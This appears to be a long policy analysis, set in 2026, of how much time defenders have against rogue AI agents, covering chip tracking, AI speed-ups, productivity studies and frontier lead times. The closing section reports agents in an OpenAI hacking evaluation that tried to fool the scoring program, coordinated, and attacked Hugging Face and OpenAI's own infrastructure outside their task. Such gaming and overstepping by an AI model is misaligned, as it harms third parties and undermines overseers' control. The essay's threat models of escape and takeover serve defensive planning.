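A record of where every chip is and what it does would reveal trade secrets and could let a government watch its opponents. These risks are much greater for monitoring how chips are used than for finding large clusters. Knowing which country a chip is in reveals little about its owner, and a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals nothing about its customers' data. Shavit's fingerprints are designed to let inspectors check a training run without routinely seeing the model, but inspectors who repeat part of the training still need protected access to confidential data.

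A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that no sensible nation would give a foreign one as much control over its critical infrastructure as a remote off switch allows. The switch would also be an attractive target for a rogue agent, which could use it to disable the computers that defenders depend on. Requiring several countries to approve each shutdown would make abuse less likely, but would slow the response to an agent that was already spreading.

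The location checks in the Chip Security Act avoid most of these dangers because, as Infobae notes, they could not turn a chip off. Anyone who found a rogue agent on a foreign server would therefore have to persuade the owner or the local police to disconnect it.

### How long for each goal?

The estimates below are judgements based on the deadlines and growth rates above. They assume that governments make this work a priority and that AI does not greatly speed up lawmaking or chip production.

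| Goal | Required time |
|---|---|
| Find nearly all large clusters | about 1 to 3 years |
| Verify how their operators use them | about 3 to 10 years |
| Find every small amount of compute that could run a stolen model | more than 20 years, if ever |

Satellite images, power figures and sales records could reveal most large clusters in about a year. The three-year figure allows the full year that the Chip Security Act gives for basic checks, then two more years for new chips to grow to about 91 per cent of the world's compute.

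Verifying use could take as little as three years if governments agreed as quickly as they did on New START and needed only another year to adapt the inspections to computers. The upper figure allows four years for stronger mechanisms, as in the Chip Security Act, three years for chips with those mechanisms to replace nearly all the older compute, and three years of negotiation if governments wait to see the technology work before starting talks. Verification would take even longer if the talks were as slow as those on chemical weapons.

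The estimate for small amounts of compute is based on the 21 years it would take for 99 per cent of untracked chips to be retired, and it assumes that no new chips escape tracking. Smuggling, foreign chips and powerful desktop computers make that assumption unrealistic. Defenders would do better to stop models from being stolen or escaping, and to use chip tracking mainly to find large training runs and to keep an escaped agent from renting or seizing a large cluster unnoticed.

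## Which parts of the work can AI speed up?

Some of the estimates so far assume that AI does not greatly speed up manufacturing, clinical trials or lawmaking. If it does, a much shorter head start might be enough. How much shorter depends on how fast AI can work and how much of the work it can do.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same is true of projects. Suppose a programme contains F months of work that nobody can compress and C months that AI can do s times faster. If the stages follow one another, the programme takes

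T = F + C/s.

If AI can speed up 24 months of a 36-month programme tenfold, the programme takes 12 + 24/10 = 14.4 months. A hundredfold speed-up would cut it to 12.2 months, and no speed-up could cut it below 12. After the tenfold speed-up, halving the 12 months that AI cannot speed up would save another six months, while making the AI infinitely fast would save only 2.4.

An ordinary software repair shows the same effect. It takes about 92 days by the earlier estimate, and only 14 of those are spent writing the repair. If AI wrote repairs ten times faster, the total would fall to about 79 days.

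F can change, though. Maintainers can release a repair early, and a government can pass a law quickly in an emergency. Amdahl's formula shows where the remaining time is spent, but people may find ways to shorten it without AI.

### A year of coding in 11 days

The most striking example of AI speeding up coding is also a defensive project. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory mistakes cause crashes and can let attackers in. The language Rust rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

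About 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. None of the new code worked at first. The models fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, then spent most of the remaining time on failed tests.

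Sumner puts the cost of the translation at about $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do it. At the same price per line, translating a program of 10 million lines would cost about $3 million.

But Bun was unusually well suited to this. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and a test suite with about a million checks could show automatically whether it did. The software in an old water plant may have no such tests. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. His one-year comparison is a guess.

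After the 11 days, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known cases where the translation had broken something that worked before. Anthropic began using the new version inside its Claude Code tool in June. But on 19 July, Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest full release was still the one from 12 May, before the team adopted the Rust code. Other users could get the new version only as a preview.

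There was still no full release 77 days after the work began. If writing the code by hand had taken a year, followed by the same 66 days of checking and waiting, reaching this point would have taken 431 days. By that comparison, the coding went about 33 times faster, but the whole job less than six times faster.

### What happens when developers write more code?

In most organisations, a colleague reviews a change before it becomes part of the program. Suppose programmers write 10 repairs a week and reviewers can check 15. If AI lets the programmers write 40, the reviewers can still check only 15. Writing four times as many repairs therefore raises output by only half, and the review queue grows by 25 repairs a week. Hiring more reviewers would help until a later stage, such as installation, became the limit.

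Something similar happened at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, of 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target ten months after setting it.

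He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They found a smaller gain, about 1.5-fold at the level of use reached by April 2026. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

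Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. It is weak evidence about security, because people notice quickly when a change breaks a program, but a vulnerability can stay hidden for decades, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD did.

The gains were also much smaller in old code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. Much of the world's most vulnerable software is old. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

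The study covered one company, which was a favourable case because it was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method. He and colleagues regard their figures as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a broader study that follows the work into later stages. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, assistants that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

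| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The last figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they could not publish a release. AI also tends to write longer code, so the first figure overstates the gain. Some developers may have adopted the tools just as they were getting busier. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a tool without AI, they found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits. That is far less than the 180 per cent rise for AI, but it shows that the method may overestimate a tool's effect.

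They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people at the later stage work no harder, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the later stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily that extra input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means the extra input is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), doubling the amount of code raises output at the later stage by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26 per cent.

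This is close to Amdahl's result, but it is about how much people produce instead of how long one project takes. Both results change if AI takes over the later stages too. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some bottlenecks are mechanical tasks that people do only because AI is not yet good at them. He suggests moving staff from writing code to releasing and maintaining it. Anthropic did something similar after Project Glasswing, when its models had found far more flaws than people could confirm.

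The benefits may be smaller for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in the number of changes made or reported problems closed after open-source projects adopted AI.

The two larger studies differ on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output kept rising as developers used the tools more, and doubled only after about nine months. If people need that long to learn, a defender who gets a model eight months before attackers do will spend the whole head start learning to use it well. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to better models, because the gains among Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply when a stronger model came out. In that case, defenders will benefit almost immediately, but so will attackers when they get the model. He and colleagues could not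 separate the two explanations in their data.

### Beyond software

Coding is only one part of a worldwide defence. For the other parts, the table lists what AI has been shown to speed up and what still takes time.

| Kind of work | What AI has sped up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and design | finding software flaws, often more than tenfold; choosing candidate drugs | confirming the results |
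| Coding | large translations, from about a year to days | review and release |
| Testing | automatic software tests and the repair of failures | tests on real equipment |
| Manufacture | mainly design and planning so far | factories, machines, materials |
| Installation | little, except where software updates itself | visits, shutdowns, owners' consent |
| Clinical evidence | little beyond preparation and analysis | recruiting patients and following them |
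| Law | research and drafting | votes, consultations, court cases |
| Diplomacy | translation, research and drafting | bargaining, trust, ratification |

AI can speed up drug discovery without speeding up clinical trials, as happened with rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to get from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, and announced the candidate in early 2021. The results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients came in late 2024. Choosing the drug faster did not shorten the time that patients needed to take it. Vaccine developers face the same problem in a pandemic, when the final trial alone can take longer than 100 days.

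Manufacturing can go faster when someone is determined to speed it up. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first Colossus supercomputer, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines that had no permits at the time. Local officials allowed this because they considered the turbines temporary. Money, an existing building and lenient officials shortened the project. AI could help plan such projects and coordinate suppliers, but it would still need machines and people, or capable robots, to do the building.

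Law and diplomacy are slow for other reasons, such as distrust between governments. The American rule on renting AI chips took effect four days after officials announced it, but a contested treaty takes years, and drafting accounts for little of that time. Faster drafting would therefore save very little time for two governments that don't trust each other. AI could save them much more by helping them check each other's data centres without revealing secrets, because that would remove one of the reasons for distrust.

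### Will the slow parts stay slow?

Much of the disagreement about acceleration is about whether F can shrink. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds to a task when other things are scarce. He lists five limits: the speed of the physical world (cells grow at the same pace however clever the scientist is), missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

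Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, because he thinks AI will eventually find ways round many of them, for example by designing better experiments or laboratory methods that need fewer slow steps. Clinical trials could also shrink if AI designs better drugs. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. This forecast is about discoveries, and he is less confident that their benefits would quickly reach poor countries, where much of a worldwide defence would have to be built.

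The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much, and this can take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. That would include hospitals and power stations, which are among the places that most need defending.

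The two developer studies fit their view fairly well, since large gains in writing code produced much smaller gains in finished software. But the studies cover tools that still needed people at the later stages, so they provide little evidence about AI that could run the whole process.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research organisation, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots could then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the number of robot factories might double about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

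If respirator production rose tenfold, the 85 million reusable respirators in the earlier estimate would take about five months to make instead of 4.3 years. But the largest speed-up may arrive after the head start has ended, because Forethought's scenario begins once AI can do nearly all mental work, and AI that capable could itself be the rogue agent.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses a well-known scenario in which AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens in mid-2030. He objects that the scenario gives this industrial power to only one side. If the strongest AI can build factories that fast, he argues, the second strongest should be able to "install a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings".

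Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and even a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He thinks a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease, but the lower end of that range is slightly optimistic. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. After a tenfold reduction, each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others and the disease would keep spreading, while an 18-fold reduction would only just be enough to stop it.

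He agrees that many of these measures look unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but argues that anyone who assumes AI can transform industry in a few years should assume the same for defence. He also thinks defences need not work perfectly, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

Buterin says this works only if three conditions hold. The leading AI must not control all the local organisations responsible for physical security. It must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control information so completely that people see no reason to defend themselves. His argument also depends on the second-strongest AI being on the defenders' side and not far behind. He accepts this and concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

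### Attackers need no permits

The obvious reply to Buterin is that installing sensors and filters would meet more delays than building factories. Factories on an empty plain disturb few people, and in the scenario he criticises, governments let AI build in special zones with little red tape. Sensors and filters have to go into buildings where people live and work, so landlords have to agree, inspectors have to approve the wiring, and some people will refuse to have a machine that tests them for infections. A rogue agent doesn't wait for permission, consultations or safety trials.

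In Amdahl's terms, the attacker has a smaller F. Suppose that the defenders and a rogue agent each have 36 months of work ahead of them. In this invented example, 12 months of the defenders' work can't be compressed, compared with only two months of the agent's. If AI speeds up everything else tenfold for both sides, the defenders need 12 + 24/10 = 14.4 months and the agent needs 2 + 34/10 = 5.4, which puts the defenders nine months behind. Faster AI can therefore make the defenders' position worse even when their tools are as good as the attacker's.

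But some of an attacker's work is slow too. An agent making a pathogen has to wait for cells to grow, obtain materials, and find people or robots to handle them. It may also have to work slowly to stay hidden, while defenders can build openly and in many places at once. If those steps also take the agent 12 months, the speed-up gives neither side an advantage.

The reply applies most strongly to equipment in private homes and to medical treatments for healthy people, who have good reason to want evidence of safety first. It matters less for some other defences. Browser makers can send a security update to hundreds of millions of people without asking each of them. Governments can put filters in their own buildings, require them in new ones, and suspend some permits in an emergency.

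Defenders can do the work that AI can't speed up early. If they finished the 12 months of such work in the example before the head start began, AI would finish the other 24 months of work in 2.4 months. This won't always be possible, since nobody can install a device that hasn't been designed. But researchers can already run year-long safety studies of germicidal lamps, governments can order respirators and negotiate inspections, and utilities can plan the shutdowns needed to replace old controllers. Much of the coding can wait, because later models will probably do it faster and more cheaply.

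## How long have leads at the AI frontier lasted?

Published figures for leads at the AI frontier range from two weeks to about a year, largely because they measure different things.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected defenders in March. A rival releases an equally capable model in April. The first developer gives the public access to its March model in June, and gives the defenders a much stronger one in August. In October, somebody publishes an open-weight model that matches the March model. This timeline contains four intervals that people often confuse, and different defences depend on each.

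| Interval | In the example | Defences that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader to nearest rival | 1 month | verifying how developers use large clusters, since a second company could now lose control of such a model |
| Restricted access to general release | 3 months | finding and repairing software flaws in private |
| One capability level to the next | 5 months | containment, and anything meant to stop a rogue agent that is itself the newest model |
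| Closed model to open-weight equivalent | 7 months | installing patches, screening DNA orders and preparing for pathogens, when the threat comes from models running without safeguards |

Tracking small amounts of compute depends on a longer interval, because an agent can't hide on an ordinary computer until its model fits on one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

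### The leader and its nearest rival

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The table uses scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 to show how long more recent leaders lasted before another company's model scored higher.

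| Leader | Released | Score | Days until another company scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | more than 84 |

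The median lead lasted a little under six weeks. That figure may exaggerate how far apart the leaders were, because most of the differences between their scores are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, is 154 to 165. The best two or three companies have had models of nearly equal general ability.

A lead in one dangerous skill can be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

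Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with skills similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos launched. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

The 16 days understate Mythos's lead, because AISI had first tested an early version of it. A newer version that AISI received later was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. It finished the second, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the newer version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about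 three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

By that measure, Mythos led GPT-5.5 by about four months of ordinary progress, though the intervals are wide enough that the true lead could be very small. The two had looked more alike partly because many of the tests had become too easy, and when two models both score nearly full marks, nobody can tell how far apart they are. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

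### From selected partners to general release

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners on 7 April 2026. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger model of the same class, long before open-source developers had fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

General release gives attackers less access to a model's capabilities than the defenders had. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban users. These safeguards sometimes fail, but an attacker has to spend time getting round them and may lose access partway through an attack. Two days after the June release, Epoch AI was still discussing what would happen if these capabilities became widely available.

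Nine weeks is therefore probably a low estimate of the time defenders had before most human attackers could use these skills freely.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once somebody publishes a model's parameters, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. The usual way to measure how far these models trail is to ask when a closed model first did as well. In yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag of a model released on date D with score S is

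lag = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability is, but defenders most need to know how long attackers will take to reach the newest closed model's level, which the lag doesn't measure.

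Open-weight models' early lags behind the frontier varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 then appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by about three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025. Its later study found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in the later study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent leading model that was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the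 recalculations. Under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag is six months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag in a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. It treats models like students taking an exam. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty δ, the chance of a correct answer is

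p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimated the overall capability of 35 models from 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind the frontier.

CAISI's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. A developer prefers to report tests on which its model does well, and it may have tuned the model to public tests. A different set of fair tests could still produce a different estimate.

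The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall but a four-month-old one in cybersecurity. AISI found that the lag varied even within cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

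A rogue agent would have to carry out long attacks, so the seven-month figure is probably more relevant to it. But AISI trusts that figure less because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might get slightly better results from them.

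Attackers who wait can also pay less. A full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus.

Later results do not settle whether open-weight models are catching up. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

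| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best available since 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best available since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
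| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 3 months; 6 months |

AISI's newer tests suggest that the lag in cybersecurity has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's general index shows a slight increase in the lag over a similar period. For defences against hacking, a lag of about six months is a reasonable central estimate, and planners should allow for one as short as four.

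### Eight months, or almost a year?

Ee and Kraprayoon gave a lag of eight months in June 2026. This is longer than most of the estimates in the table, but it matches the one CAISI published a month earlier, which may be their source. They were describing past trends in open-weight models generally, not how long one would take to match Mythos.

According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, most assessments suggest that China either already has cyber capabilities like those of Mythos or will develop them in "slightly less than a year". This forecast is for the country as a whole, so it includes models that Chinese companies or the government might never publish. The quoted figure is the upper end of a range that starts at zero, since China may already have these capabilities.

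Both figures could be right, because Mythos may take longer to match than an ordinary frontier model. If open-weight models keep improving at the old rate, four to seven months behind the trend, and Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, they would match Mythos 11 to 14 months after its launch, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the recent jump. They might repeat it much sooner, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-5.5.

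Chinese developers might also fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* contrasts a September 2026 estimate that they trail by three to six months with a possible lag of up to nine months. Tighter American rules on renting chips have reportedly delayed Z.ai's releases. The nine-month figure is speculative, and a lag that long would matter less to defenders if companies such as Amazon kept publishing strong models in the United States.

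### From one capability level to the next

If the danger is the leader's own next model, the relevant interval is the time between one capability level and the next.

OpenAI's safety framework provides one example with specific dates. It rates a model's cyber capability "High" if, for instance, the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and "Critical" if, for instance, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first applied the High rating in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

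The two ratings were 208 days apart, or just under seven months. The true interval could be somewhat different, because OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution and both levels depend on its own judgement. But outside tests also show a large improvement between recent models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

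Capability levels such as these are useful for setting rules but too coarse for measuring speed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of task that a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then let the model try it. They fit a curve to the results, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The value of β determines how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.

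If β is 1 (an illustrative value), a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 4-hour task 80 per cent of the time and a 64-hour task 20 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent chance of success may be enough for an agent that can try again without being noticed.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months.

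The most recent values are much less reliable. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not properly measure longer horizons. To estimate a model's horizon, researchers need plenty of tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly all the longest ones, one extra success or failure can move the estimate by many hours. METR also corrected its calculations in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. This smaller change equals less than six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

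Suppose a defensive programme takes 12 months and begins when the best model has a 16-hour horizon. The table shows what would happen by the end of it at three rates of progress.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 52 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 128 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 275 hours |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, to a little over three working weeks. A defence designed against the first month's models would have to withstand very different models by the time it was ready.

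If the trend continued, the time horizon METR measures would double nine times during a three-year programme, a 512-fold increase, but nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a longer time horizon doesn't mean that a model has improved equally at laboratory work or persuasion.

AISI makes similar estimates for cybersecurity, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted, though AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a new trend.

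If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an open-weight model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the leader can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 per cent as long. An attacker with the weaker model may still be able to break into a poorly protected hospital, so defenders cannot assume that having the better model makes them safe.

### Unreleased and stolen models

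Nearly all these intervals begin when a company announces or releases a model, but its staff can use it earlier. OpenAI, for example, described Astra's internal test results almost four weeks before it began releasing the model to customers.

Unreleased models also distort comparisons between companies. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Epoch AI therefore thinks it may have underestimated the open-weight lag. But followers may also have unreleased models, in which case the most capable potential attackers could be closer to the frontier than public results suggest.

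Theft could remove the lag altogether, and none of the measured lags provides any evidence about how likely it is.

Distillation is a slower way to acquire another company's capabilities. A developer collects many of a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Tom's Hardware reports that many people credit this method for much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, but Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation extremely difficult to stop. The observed lags already reflect any past distillation, so better defences could make future lags longer.

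A long average lag gives little reassurance about theft, because a single theft is enough to end the lead. If a developer had a 5 per cent chance each month of having its model stolen (an invented figure), the chance of a theft within seven months, before an open-weight equivalent was due, would be about 30 per cent.

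## When does the head start end, and has it ended already?

A head start against rogue agents ends when an agent can do enough damage, unlike a developer's lead, which ends when somebody else has an equally capable model. The date therefore depends on how much damage counts as enough, and four end points are plausible.

| End point | What the agent can do | What has to be ready by then |
|---|---|---|
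| Unauthorised action | break into systems that its operators never meant it to touch | sealed test environments, monitoring, repaired internet-facing software |
| Self-support | copy itself to other computers and keep running without its developer | protection against model theft, customer checks by cloud companies |
| Resistance to removal | keep running while people who know about it try to shut it down | chip tracking, legal authority to disconnect machines |
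| Worldwide harm | cause a catastrophe although people have prepared for one | respirators, pathogen monitoring, isolated industrial equipment |

An agent might not reach them in this order. An agent running in its developer's own data centre doesn't need to copy itself as long as the developer keeps it running. An agent could also cause worldwide harm without ever resisting removal, for example by persuading somebody to release a pathogen. Usually, though, an agent that people can easily switch off has little time to do anything worse.

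A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This definition spans the table's categories, because an agent that nobody has noticed would meet the definition even if switching the agent off would take only a minute.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

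The largest known case of unauthorised action happened at OpenAI in July 2026. To measure how well its models could hack, the company ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, intending to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700, nearly all copies of an unreleased research model, went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

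The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into by the required method, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. METR's investigators, who had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, concluded that the agents were searching Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scoring worked, rather than for answers, as Fortune (2026) had reported. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They were trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

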